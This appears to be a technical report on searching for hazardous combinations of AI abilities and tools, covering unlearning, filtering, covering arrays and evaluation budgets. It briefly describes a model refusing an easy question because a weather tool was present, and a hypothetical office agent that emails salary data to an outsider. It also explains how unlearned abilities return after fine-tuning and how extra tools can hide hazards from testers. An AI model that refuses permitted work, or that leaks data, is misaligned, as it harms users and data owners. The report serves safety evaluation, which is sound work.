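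The filtered models could still answer the questions when the evaluators supplied a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could replace the missing knowledge. If the harm requires the knowledge and one other ability, the evaluator has two hazardous combinations to find, because the other ability can be paired with either the knowledge or the search tool.

Filtering removes much less when other training can supply the same ability. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, while a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5%. The released model therefore kept about nine-tenths of the ability. Much of what remained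 probably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

*Unlearning* is further training meant to make a model lose an ability. It can change the model's answers without removing the underlying knowledge. The method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced the success of hazardous open-ended requests by 91.4% in one model, but the model's score on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. In the settings where that score fell substantially, general knowledge fell too.

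When unlearning does lower a score, the effect may not last. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that a standard method reduced the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model, on questions about hazardous biology from 64.8% to 38.9%. After 25 steps of fine-tuning, the score rose back to 61.0%. A new method slowed the recovery, but the model still reached 58.4% after 100 steps.

The third switch is fine-tuning. Developers use it to teach models to refuse, which usually leaves the ability intact. Fine-tuning can also raise abilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas, to estimate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

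An evaluator can also fine-tune a model to check whether an ability is really off, but the fine-tuning may teach the ability afresh instead of uncovering it. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the word "unlearning" too freely, therefore recommends comparing the model's recovery with that of a model retrained without the data to be unlearned. *Representational Inertia* (2026) restored unlearned knowledge by copying the original model's internal signals into the altered one, but similarly warns that those signals may have supplied the answers.

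### What else each method damages

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared four methods of removing medical knowledge from models with about one billion parameters. Their method alternates ordinary training on filtered data with occasional steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. The first three columns of numbers show how much the model's error on test questions increased compared with an unfiltered model, which was trained on everything. The last column shows how much medical text it takes to make the model predict such text as well as the unfiltered model does.

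| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge | Tokens to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

Every method also reduced the model's ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine. Suppression was the most selective, reducing ability in biology about a seventh as much as in medicine, compared with a third as much for filtering documents. Suppression was also the hardest to undo, but the 2.09 million tokens needed to undo it are only about 0.01% of the text in the original training.

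Filtering looks far weaker here than in the study by O'Brien and colleagues, where it withstood 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured different things. A model may quickly learn to predict medical text as well as before while still lacking the facts needed to answer hard questions.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that removing a subject from a model can also remove much of its safe knowledge of neighbouring subjects, while its score on general tests stays high. Tests of whether the removal worked can mislead too. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-option hazardous-biology questions, so a model could reach that score without knowing any biology.

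### Removable modules

A model built with removable parts is the closest thing to an exact switch. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the model. Removing the module after training takes away most of what the model learned from that text.

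One training run with four modules gives 2⁴ = 16 on/off settings, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. Finding one hazardous triple among 40 abilities by halving takes up to 21 tests, and with filtering each test could require training a new model.

In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing modules worked about as well as filtering, and fine-tuning on about half a million tokens did not restore much more than it did after filtering. But the method works less well when subjects overlap, and Roland and colleagues did not test it on models trained to follow instructions. They measured how well the model predicted text on each subject but did not test it on tasks that need two subjects at once, which a search for hazardous combinations would depend on.

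Switching off a module also removes less of an ability when the training data lacks labels. Roland and colleagues express what remains as the share of ordinary training that would produce the same performance. With half the data unlabelled, this share was 0.60 for modules and 0.85 for filtering. It can't fall to zero even with perfect removal, because general language skill helps with every subject.

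Adding modules to a finished model is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of an existing model. After those parts were removed, but before a further clean-up step, the rest of the model still scored 64.3% on questions about that knowledge. Modules can also make training less efficient. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an early version of the approach produced a fully trained model that was about as good as a model trained on filtered data was after only 20% of its training.

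### How a leaky switch misleads a search

Suppose a harm requires three abilities, A, B and C, and occurs in 30% of runs when the model has all three. With exact switches, turning off any one ability would stop the harm. If each switch instead leaves 70% of the ability it targets, switching off A reduces the harm to 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of runs. Such a switch would still remove more than Moonshot's filtering, which left about 90%.

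| Abilities switched off | Harmful runs, exact switch | Harmful runs, leaky switch | Chance that 20 runs show harm, leaky switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 99.9% |
| A | 0% | 21% | 99.1% |
| A and B | 0% | 14.7% | 95.8% |
| A, B and C | 0% | 10.3% | 88.6% |

An evaluator who switches off A will almost certainly still see harm and conclude that A is unnecessary. If only A stays partly on when switched off, a halving search that starts with A discards it and reports B and C as the complete combination. Retesting B and C with A switched off doesn't expose the mistake, because A is still partly on. If all three abilities stay partly on, the harm usually appears even with everything switched off, and none of them looks necessary.

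More runs make this worse, because each run is another chance to see the harm. For 20 runs to have a 95% chance of showing no harm, the switch would have to remove more than 99% of the ability. The evaluator could compare rates instead of using yes-or-no verdicts, but reliably distinguishing a rate of 21% from one of 30% takes about 370 runs in each setting.

A switch that removes too much causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the harm doesn't require biology, but unlearning biology also weakens the model's general reasoning, so the harm occurs in 3% of runs instead of 30%. Twenty runs then have a 54% chance of showing no harm, which would make biology look necessary. To catch this, the evaluator can give the altered model harmless tasks of similar difficulty that don't involve biology. If it fails those too, the evaluator can't conclude from the safe verdict that the harm depends on biology.

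## Software interaction testing and hazards that extra tools can hide

Most of the savings so far depend on the system being monotone. If an extra tool can hide a hazard, an agent may pass a test with every tool on and still be dangerous with fewer. Software testers use *covering arrays*, sets of tests that don't assume monotonicity. For 40 tools, nine tests are enough to try every on/off setting of every two tools, and 26 or fewer are enough for every three. These tests can reveal that a hazard exists, but identifying the settings responsible takes more tests. If several tools can each hide a hazard, even detecting it can take hundreds of tests.

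### How an extra tool can hide a hazard

The office agent in the halving example emails salary figures to an outsider when file search, the archive opener and the email sender are all on. Adding a seventeenth tool could stop this in several ways. A filter on outgoing mail could block the message. If the tool is a staff-only shared folder, the agent might put the file there instead of emailing it. An unrelated tool could distract the agent, or its description could lead the model to refuse the request.

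The agent is then safe with all 17 tools on. In a monotone system, that result would show that all 131,072 possible sets are safe. Here it shows only that the full set is safe, and a user who removes the seventeenth tool gets a dangerous agent. Halving can't start, because it needs a harmful set to search. Safe sets also become unreliable evidence that a list of hazards is complete, since any of them might be safe only because of the extra tool.

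If the evaluator knows that a tool can only suppress harm, they can treat its absence as the item to add, such as "no filter" instead of "filter". Adding an item then never removes a hazard, so the earlier methods work again. But the evaluator may not know which tools suppress harm, and some tools can both suppress and enable it. A shared folder can provide a harmless way to carry out one request, but it can also be used to leak files if it allows public links.

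### Evidence that unneeded tools change behaviour

The clearest evidence comes from *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 500 easy questions, first with no tool and then with a related tool that couldn't answer the question. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It could identify an anemometer without a tool, but when a weather tool was available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Accuracy barely changed for two models.

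These tests used harmless questions and models from 2024 and 2025. If an unneeded tool reduced a harm in the same proportion as Flash-Lite's correct answers, a hazard that appears in 30% of runs would appear in about 7%. An evaluator would miss it 23% of the time with 20 runs, and would need 95 runs to bring the miss rate below 0.1%. The tool would also be an unreliable safeguard, because a developer could bring the hidden hazard back by editing a prompt. Adding one sentence to the model's instructions raised the share of correct answers by up to 45.6 percentage points.

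Evidence is mixed on whether giving a model more tools lowers its performance. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that several models completed fewer tasks as irrelevant tools were added, and *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library from 100 to 500 tools sometimes lowered accuracy. In *InData* (2025), however, large models did better with all 100 tools than with only the ones they needed, while small models did worse. In *ToolDreamer* (2025), performance stayed steady as the number of tools grew from ten to each model's limit, which was about 50 for one model and 128 for the other. A larger collection could not have been tested all at once.

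Extra tools can also make harm more likely. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that process both images and text refused harmful requests less often when using tools. One suggested reason is that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in how models refuse appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

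This second effect is compatible with monotonicity, but it can make the list of hazards much longer. Suppose a model refuses to leak data when it has only a mail reader and a sender, but complies when any one of 30 unrelated tools is also on. The evaluator then has to find 30 hazardous triples that all contain those two tools. In the SkillReact control, models complied most often with no skills installed, which shows that extra skills can also make models comply less often.

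### Trying every setting of a few tools

A covering array of *strength* *t* is a list of tests in which every combination of on/off settings for any *t* items appears at least once. At strength two, each pair of tools appears with both on, both off, and each on without the other. The array can therefore reveal a hazard that requires one tool to be on and another off.

An array for ten tools, A to J, needs only six tests, although the tools have 1,024 possible on/off settings. The first test has every tool on. Each tool is also on in two of the other five tests, with a different pair of tests for each tool. There are enough pairs because five tests can be paired in ten ways.

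| Test | Tools on |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, H, J |
| 6 | D, G, I, J |

Every tool, and so every pair, is on in test 1. Each tool is also on in two of the last five tests, and no two tools are on in the same two, so each member of a pair is on at least once without the other. One or both members are on in at most four of those five tests, so both are off in at least one.

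*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact minimum number of tests at strength two. An array of *N* tests can handle up to C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) tools, where the brackets mean rounding up. Eight tests can handle up to 35 tools and nine can handle up to 56, so 40 tools need nine tests.

The minimum number of tests for 40 tools at strength three is between 18 and 26. The lower limit comes from an inequality in Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*. The tests that have one chosen tool on must form a strength-two array for the other 39, which takes at least nine tests, and so must the tests that have it off.

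The upper limit comes from a doubling method that starts with ten tools, for which 12 tests are enough at strength three. Each tool gets a twin, which has the same setting as the original in those 12 tests. The evaluator then adds the six tests in the table above, with each twin set to the opposite of its original, for a total of 18 tests for 20 tools. The first 12 tests cover every triple that doesn't include a tool and its twin. For triples that do, they cover the settings in which the two match, and the six added tests cover the settings in which they differ. Doubling again to 40 tools adds the eight tests of a strength-two array for 20 tools, for a total of 26.

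For a fixed strength *t*, Lawrence and colleagues report that the minimum number of tests grows in proportion to log *n*. It grows much faster with *t*. If each tool is on with probability one half, a random test contains a particular setting of *t* tools with probability 1/2^*t*, so random lists need at most about 2^*t* × *t* × log *n* tests. For 40 tools, the same argument proves that 220 tests are enough at strength four and about 1,230 at strength six.

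An array's strength must be at least the number of settings a hazard depends on, including tools that have to be off. The salary leak needs three tools on and the filter off, so an array needs strength four to be certain to reveal it. If the agent gets distracted whenever many tools are on, the hazard depends on more than a small group of settings. In the six-test array, 15 pairs of tools, including A and J, are on together only in test 1, which has all ten tools on. If having all ten on confuses the agent, the array misses a hazard in any of those pairs.

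### How many factors software faults involve

Covering arrays are useful in software testing because most known faults depend on few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. A single condition triggered 67% of the failures, at most two conditions triggered 93%, and at most three triggered 98%.

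Their earlier studies found similar patterns. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have caught 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists six studies in which the most complex failure needed four to six conditions, but calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

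About 1,230 tests could reveal nearly all the hazards among an AI agent's 40 tools if those hazards followed the same pattern, but there are several reasons to doubt that they do. Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, whereas an agent chooses each action in response to earlier results. A software fault often comes from a specific condition in the code, but a language model receives descriptions of all its tools, and any of them may affect what it does. Faults that require many conditions are also harder to notice, so bug reports may undercount them. Attackers deliberately look for rare combinations, so catching 98% of faults protects less against them than against accidents.

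Kuhn and colleagues summarise an early test of an AI system, the Remote Agent, which planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing all pairs of input values found more than 80% of two types of planning error, but only about half of the faults in the software's engine and interfaces.

### Combinatorial tests of modern AI models

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, compared covering arrays with other ways of choosing tests. They asked four models questions about images, then degraded both the image and the text. They used five kinds of change to each, at four strengths, for 400 combinations. Two Qwen models answered 540 and 658 of the 1,500 questions correctly both without changes and under each of the 40 single changes. The models got between 26% and 29% of those questions wrong under at least one combination, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined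 tests.

The table shows how many of the affected questions each method found with 25 tests per question.

| Order of tests | Affected questions found |
|---|---|
| Random | 43–44% |
| Strength-two covering array | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Order learned from other models | 80% |

The covering arrays treated the kind and strength of each of the two changes as separate factors. They covered every pair of these four factors, but a failure could depend on all four. For an evaluator of agents, the last row suggests first testing the combinations that were dangerous in earlier models.

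Testing the strongest changes first also missed failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed at a weaker setting. Similarly, a test that finds no hazard with every tool on can miss one that appears with fewer tools, but the comparison isn't exact because the stronger changes did not always include the weaker ones.

Results from pairs can predict average behaviour well. *TESTIFAI*, a method by Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), tests a model on one or two changes at a time and trains a second model to predict the effect of three or four. On five classification tasks, it estimated overall accuracy with an error below 7% and used 60% to 80% fewer model calls. The method is poorly suited to finding hazardous sets of three tools, because tests of only one or two of the tools give no sign of danger.

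### From covering a fault to locating it

A harmful test in a covering array doesn't identify the cause. If only test 1 in the ten-tool table is harmful, any of the 15 pairs that appear together only in that test could be responsible. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) credits Colbourn and McClary with two stronger kinds of list. Both are defined in terms of *interactions*, where an interaction is a particular setting of *t* items, such as "A on and B off".

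A *locating array* gives a different set of harmful tests for every possible set of up to *d* faulty interactions, so the evaluator can find the cause by comparing the results with each possibility. In a *detecting array*, every harmless interaction also appears in at least one safe test, so the evaluator can cross out everything that appears in a safe test, as with cover-free families. *Disjoint spread systems and fault location* (2021) notes that crossing out can be faster than comparing.

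Locating even one fault takes considerably more tests than covering it. For ten on/off factors at strength two, *Using simulated annealing for locating array construction* (Konishi, Kojima and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 tests as the proven minimum, compared with six for covering. It also reports a 39-test list that can locate one two-way fault among 199 options of the GCC compiler. The locating figures for 40 tools in the next table come from *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023). The detecting figures come from the same kind of random-list argument as above, so shorter lists probably exist.

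| Task for 40 on/off tools | Strength two | Strength three |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every interaction | 9 | 18–26 |
| Locate one fault | at most 24 | at most 86 |
| Detecting array for one fault | at most 98 | at most 259 |

Protecting against wrong verdicts requires more tests. If any two possible faults must differ in at least four tests instead of one, the smallest known strength-two locating array for 40 tools grows from 24 tests to 47.

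An adaptive evaluator can locate a single fault with fewer tests. Once a test from the 26-test array is harmful, the evaluator reverses the settings of half the tools and checks whether the harm disappears. The halving search then works as before, except that each tool is either kept as in the harmful test or reversed, instead of being turned on or off. It finds the three settings in at most 18 more tests, for a total of at most 44 instead of 86. This works only if the reversed settings do not trigger a second fault.

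Locating two or more faults may be impossible when every factor is either on or off. Suppose the agent is harmful whenever A is on. One explanation is that "A and B on" and "A on, B off" are both faulty. Another is the same pair of faults with C in place of B. Both imply the same result for every possible test. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by always choosing the simplest explanation, but no list of tests is then guaranteed to separate every pair of faults. Monotonicity removes this problem because a hazard never requires a tool to be off, which is why the earlier fixed lists could find five hazardous triples.

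### Tools that suppress every hazard

Group-testing researchers study a simpler departure from monotonicity, in which an item called an *inhibitor* makes any test containing it negative. A test of an agent's tools would then show harm only if it includes a complete hazardous combination and no inhibitor.

One inhibitor hardly changes the counting bound. It could be any of at most 35 tools outside the hazardous triples, which adds about five bits and raises the running example's bound from 60 tests to 65. But a single test no longer shows whether any hazard exists. To rule out every hazardous triple when there may be up to *q* inhibitors, the evaluator must test each triple with each choice of *q* other tools turned off, though one test can cover many of these cases. If no test covers a case, those *q* tools could be hiding that triple. Adaptive testing doesn't avoid this requirement, because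 every test returns "safe" until one reveals a hazard.

If one of 40 tools is an inhibitor, 28 tests are enough to guarantee that at least one switches it off and leaves a hazardous triple on. Each test switches off one row, column or diagonal of the seven-by-seven grid from the search with scores. The inhibitor is in four of these groups, and the triple's tools appear in at most three of those four, so at least one group contains the inhibitor and none of the triple. Any plan with this guarantee needs at least ten tests, because a single test can cover at most 40,600 of the 365,560 ways to choose a triple and one other tool.

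A harmful verdict also means that none of the tools still on is an inhibitor. Those tools form a monotone system, so halving finds a hazardous triple in at most 18 more tests. If the test with everything on was safe, the inhibitor must be among the seven or fewer tools in the group that was off. The evaluator can find it in at most three tests by repeatedly adding half of the remaining candidates to the triple and checking whether the harm disappears. The rest of the search then proceeds as before with the inhibitor off. For five separate triples, dealing with the inhibitor adds at most 31 tests to the earlier total of 113.

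More inhibitors make the problem much harder. With up to five inhibitors, checking whether any hazardous triple exists takes at least 179 tests, and the best guarantee from random lists is about 3,900 tests. The lower bound that Michel and Scott proved for cover-free families also applies here, with *q* in place of *s*. With enough inhibitors, the evaluator may as well test every triple by itself. For 40 tools, that takes 9,880 tests however many inhibitors there are, because every tool outside the triple being tested is off.

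## What real evaluation budgets can buy

Finding the five hazardous triples in the running example costs about $6,000 if each run costs as much as an average run on a public agent leaderboard, and about $1.5 million if each run is a long research task. A human trial can cost $1.9 million and produce only one verdict. Time may be a tighter limit than money. The adaptive search takes up to 106 rounds, and an evaluator with 30 days of access can complete that many only if each round takes less than seven hours.

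### Published costs and durations

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 to run agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks. Each run cost $1.84 and used 115,000 tokens on average. Using hundreds of machines at once cut the time from weeks to hours. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800.

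The cost of a single run ranges from cents to hundreds of dollars or more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the cost of testing one agent on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 programming tasks, as $4 to $1,600, or 8 cents to $32 per run. A PaperBench run, in which an agent spends 12 hours trying to replicate a machine-learning paper, costs about $475 including grading. METR let each of six models spend up to $10,000 on a single research task, according to The Decoder.

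Paying more doesn't always get better performance. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test solved 40% of the tasks, while another solved 42% for $171. An evaluator planning thousands of runs can save a lot of money by first comparing a few scaffolds on known hazards. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that inconsistent cost accounting distorts comparisons between agents, so published prices are only a rough guide to which scaffolds to choose.

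Staff time can add more to the schedule than the runs do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation with about 1,000 runs per model, six for each task. The runs should take about a day, but with setup, restarts and checks for cheating, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Trials with people are slower still. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work similar to making a virus. In the trial, 77 people could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. There were 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. METR (2026) reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year.

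| Evaluation | Date | Size | Cost | Cost per run or person | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | October 2025 | 21,730 runs | $40,000 | $1.84 | hours, with parallel machines | Kapoor and colleagues |
| One agent, eight benchmarks | March 2026 | eight benchmarks | $800 (median) | – | – | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, one agent | April 2026 | 50 runs | $4–$1,600 | $0.08–$32 | – | Hugging Face |
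| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions), one agent | April 2026 | 75 runs | $5,500 | $73 | 24 hours per run | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench, one agent | April 2026 | 20 runs | $9,500 | $475 | 12 hours per run | Hugging Face |
| Time-horizon evaluation, one model | May 2026 | about 1,000 runs | – | – | at least 1–2 weeks | METR |
| Biology trial with beginners | June–August 2025 | 153 people | $1.9 million | $12,400 | 8 weeks | METR |

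Most of the figures on Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* come from running each task once. Hugging Face estimates that running each task eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The leaderboard's page now shows a total of 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models.

### From tests to money

The cost of a search is

cost = tests × runs per test × cost per run

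At 20 runs per test, the 160-test adaptive search takes up to 3,200 runs. The fixed list of 200 tests, which works well if the triples share no tools, takes 4,000. The fixed list of 5,300 tests, which works for any arrangement of up to five triples, takes 106,000. The table shows what each search costs at the leaderboard's average price, the top price for SWE-bench Verified Mini, and the PaperBench price.

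| Search | Runs | At $1.84 per run | At $32 per run | At $475 per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3,200 | $5,900 | $102,000 | $1.5 million |
| Fixed, separate triples | 4,000 | $7,400 | $128,000 | $1.9 million |
| Fixed, any arrangement | 106,000 | $195,000 | $3.4 million | $50 million |

The 20 runs needed to judge one set of tools safe would cost $9,500 at the PaperBench price, as much as testing an agent on the whole benchmark.

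Better methods can cut the cost of the adaptive search from $1.5 million to about $260,000, at $475 per run. Stopping each test at its first harmful run reduces the search from 3,200 runs to about 2,400. Using the eight designed safe sets reduces it to about 1,400, and using transcripts reduces it to about 540.

Rare harms take more runs to rule out. If a hazardous set causes harm in 1% of runs instead of 30%, a safe verdict takes 688 runs instead of 20. The search with the eight designed sets then takes about 48,000 runs, even if each test stops at the first harmful run. That costs about $89,000 at the leaderboard's average price and $23 million at the PaperBench price. Making the harm occur more often, for example by writing a better attack, may save more than shortening the list of tests.

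*EarlyEval* (2026) describes another way to save money by predicting a run's outcome before it ends. It reports that this greatly reduces steps and tokens while preserving agents' measured success rates. The method is riskier when testing for hazards, because stopping a run that looks safe would miss any leak near the end. A run can still be stopped without loss once the harm has occurred.

These prices cover computing and some automated grading, but not people's time. If someone spent five minutes checking each transcript, 3,200 runs would take about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The 106,000 runs would take more than four years of full-time work. Checking only the runs that a grader flags takes far less time, but reviewers won't see the harms that the grader misses.

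### How access windows limit adaptive searches

The time a search takes is

elapsed time = rounds × time per round

The 20 runs of a test can all happen at once, which saves time but means the remaining runs can't be skipped after the first harmful one. The 55 tests of safe sets at the end of the adaptive search can also happen at once. The other 105 tests each depend on earlier results, so the search takes up to 106 rounds.

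Evaluators often have little time before a model's release. According to METR, companies typically plan to deploy a model days or a few weeks after they finish training it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a US executive order, calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to some models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. This access applies to models that the director of the National Security Agency designates for their advanced cyber capabilities.

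An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The table shows how many rounds fit into each period.

| Time per round | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 336 | 720 | 2,160 |
| 12 hours (a PaperBench run) | 28 | 60 | 180 |
| 24 hours (an MLE-Bench run) | 14 | 30 | 90 |
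| 1–2 weeks (METR's usual process) | 1–2 | 2–4 | 6–12 |
| 8 weeks (the biology trial) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The adaptive search takes less than five days with hour-long rounds and 53 days with 12-hour rounds, which is over the 30-day limit. Running possible follow-up tests early cuts the number of rounds to 61 but raises the number of tests from 160 to 205. At 12 hours each, 61 rounds take 30.5 days, still slightly over the limit.

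The two-round plan suits these time limits much better. If the five triples share no tools, the plan takes about 148 tests, or just under 3,000 runs. Two rounds of one to two weeks each fit within 30 days, even with time for people to check the results. The second round should also be faster, because the evaluator will already have set up access and chosen a scaffold.

A fixed list takes one round, but that round is short only if the evaluator can run enough copies of the agent at once. At 1,000 runs a day, about the pace METR considers possible in theory, 4,000 runs take four days and 106,000 take 106 days. Finishing the 106,000 runs within 30 days would require more than 3,500 runs a day.

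Human trials don't fit within 30 days. Even in a computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a group of ten people worked over two months. METR therefore proposes running human trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, to check the results of faster tests. At two results a year, 160 tests would take 80 years. METR also limits the proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse, which excludes models that anyone can download.

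The system may also change before a long search ends. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping its name. An adaptive search could then combine verdicts on two different models. Repeating a few early tests at the end would catch some of these changes. In the biology trial the change was deliberate, and participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out partway through the study.

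Outsiders cannot easily judge how many rounds the US framework allows in practice. The White House finalised it in August 2026 without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had declined to produce key documents. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may also share those models with foreign governments.

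Some evaluators may not get early access to new models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports that the UK's AI Security Institute won't be able to test new models from the two companies. An evaluator without early access can't complete any rounds of evaluation before release, whatever its budget.

### What three budgets can search

The same arithmetic shows how large a problem an evaluator can afford to search. Suppose all hazardous combinations have *r* tools and share none. Finding each one takes *r* searches of log₂ *n* tests (rounded up), *r* − 1 checks and one test to start. The total is

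tests = *s* × *r* × (log₂ *n* + 1) + *m*

where *m* is the number of random safe sets needed to show that the list is complete. With 40 tools, *m* is 40 for pairs, 55 for triples and 78 for sets of four. For the running example, the formula gives 5 × 3 × 7 + 55 = 160.

The first budget is $40,000 for an automated suite at $1.84 per run, which buys 1,086 tests of 20 runs each. The second is $1.9 million for an agent evaluation at $475 per run, which buys 200 tests. The third is $1.9 million for one human trial. The middle columns show the largest number of combinations the evaluator can find among 40 tools while proving that no others up to that size remain.

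| Budget | Tests | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four | Most tools if there are five triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap automated suite, $40,000 | 1,086 | 20 | 13 | 10 | over a trillion |
| Expensive agent evaluation, $1.9 million | 200 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 128 |
| Human trial, $1.9 million | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first row, the number of tools, not the budget, limits how many triples the suite can find. Forty tools can form at most 13 separate triples, and finding all 13 takes only 328 tests. The cheap suite can also handle much larger combinations, since finding any set of separate, equal-sized combinations among 40 tools takes fewer than 700 tests. No agent can use a trillion tools, but that figure shows how slowly the number of tests needed grows with *n*. With 1,000 tools, the cheap suite can find 30 separate triples.

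The expensive evaluation is more limited. If there are only two hazardous combinations, it can find them when each contains at most eight tools. If there is only one, that combination can contain up to 25 tools.

Both automated budgets can be too small when combinations overlap or differ in size. The earlier example with 24 tools, where small combinations hide a large one, can take 4,095 tests. At 20 runs each, these cost about $151,000 at the cheap price and $39 million at the expensive one. Fixing the tests in advance also reduces how many combinations a budget can locate. If a random list of tests has to work for any arrangement of hazardous triples among 40 tools, the cheap budget covers two triples (about 580 tests) but not three (about 1,450).

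A human trial with two groups gives one verdict, so it can distinguish between only two possibilities. If the evaluator knew that exactly one of two AI models was hazardous by itself, the trial could show which (*n* = 2, *s* = 1, *r* = 1). Testing all the models at once is a better use of the trial. In the biology trial, participants could use any mix of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If the system were monotone and the verdict reliable, a safe result would mean that every combination of those models was safe for the tasks and users in the trial.

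The trial's result is weak evidence because few participants in either group succeeded. Only 5.2% of the group with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. Hong and colleagues calculate that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 440 people in each group. The participants may also have got less from the models than skilled users would, since 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse.

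A trial with more groups can produce several results. To check whether two AI models are hazardous only together, the evaluator needs four groups: one with both models, one with each model alone and one with neither. If each group is as large as the original ones, the trial needs about 300 people. It should cost less than twice as much as the original because, according to METR, most of the costs are fixed. An evaluator could therefore use cheap automated tests to find a suspicious pair and a human trial to check it. The trial would correct false alarms, but it wouldn't find a pair that the automated tests missed.

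### Testing the most plausible combinations first

Evaluators rarely treat all 9,880 triples as equally likely to be hazardous. A mail reader, a file search tool and an email sender are more worrying together than a clock, a calculator and a map. An evaluator could rank the triples by how plausibly they could be hazardous and test the top 100, each with only its three tools turned on.

If all five hazards are among those 100 triples, the counting bound falls from 60 tests to 27. Halving already finds five triples in 105 tests, so testing the whole ranked list saves only five tests. The list mainly saves time, because the evaluator can test all 100 triples in one round.

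In the table, the evaluator tests the top 100 first, then finds any remaining triples by halving and uses random safe sets to show that the list is complete. The five triples share no tools.

| Hazards among the top 100 | Tests | Rounds | Cost at $475 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 160 | 106 | $1.5 million |
| All five | 155 | 2 | $1.5 million |
| Three | 197 | 44 | $1.9 million |
| None | 260 | 107 | $2.5 million |

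A good ranking cuts the search from 106 rounds to two. A useless ranking adds 100 tests, or about $950,000 at this price, but the evaluator still finds every hazard. Those 100 tests would cost less than $4,000 at the leaderboard's average price, so a ranking is worth trying there even if it is probably wrong.

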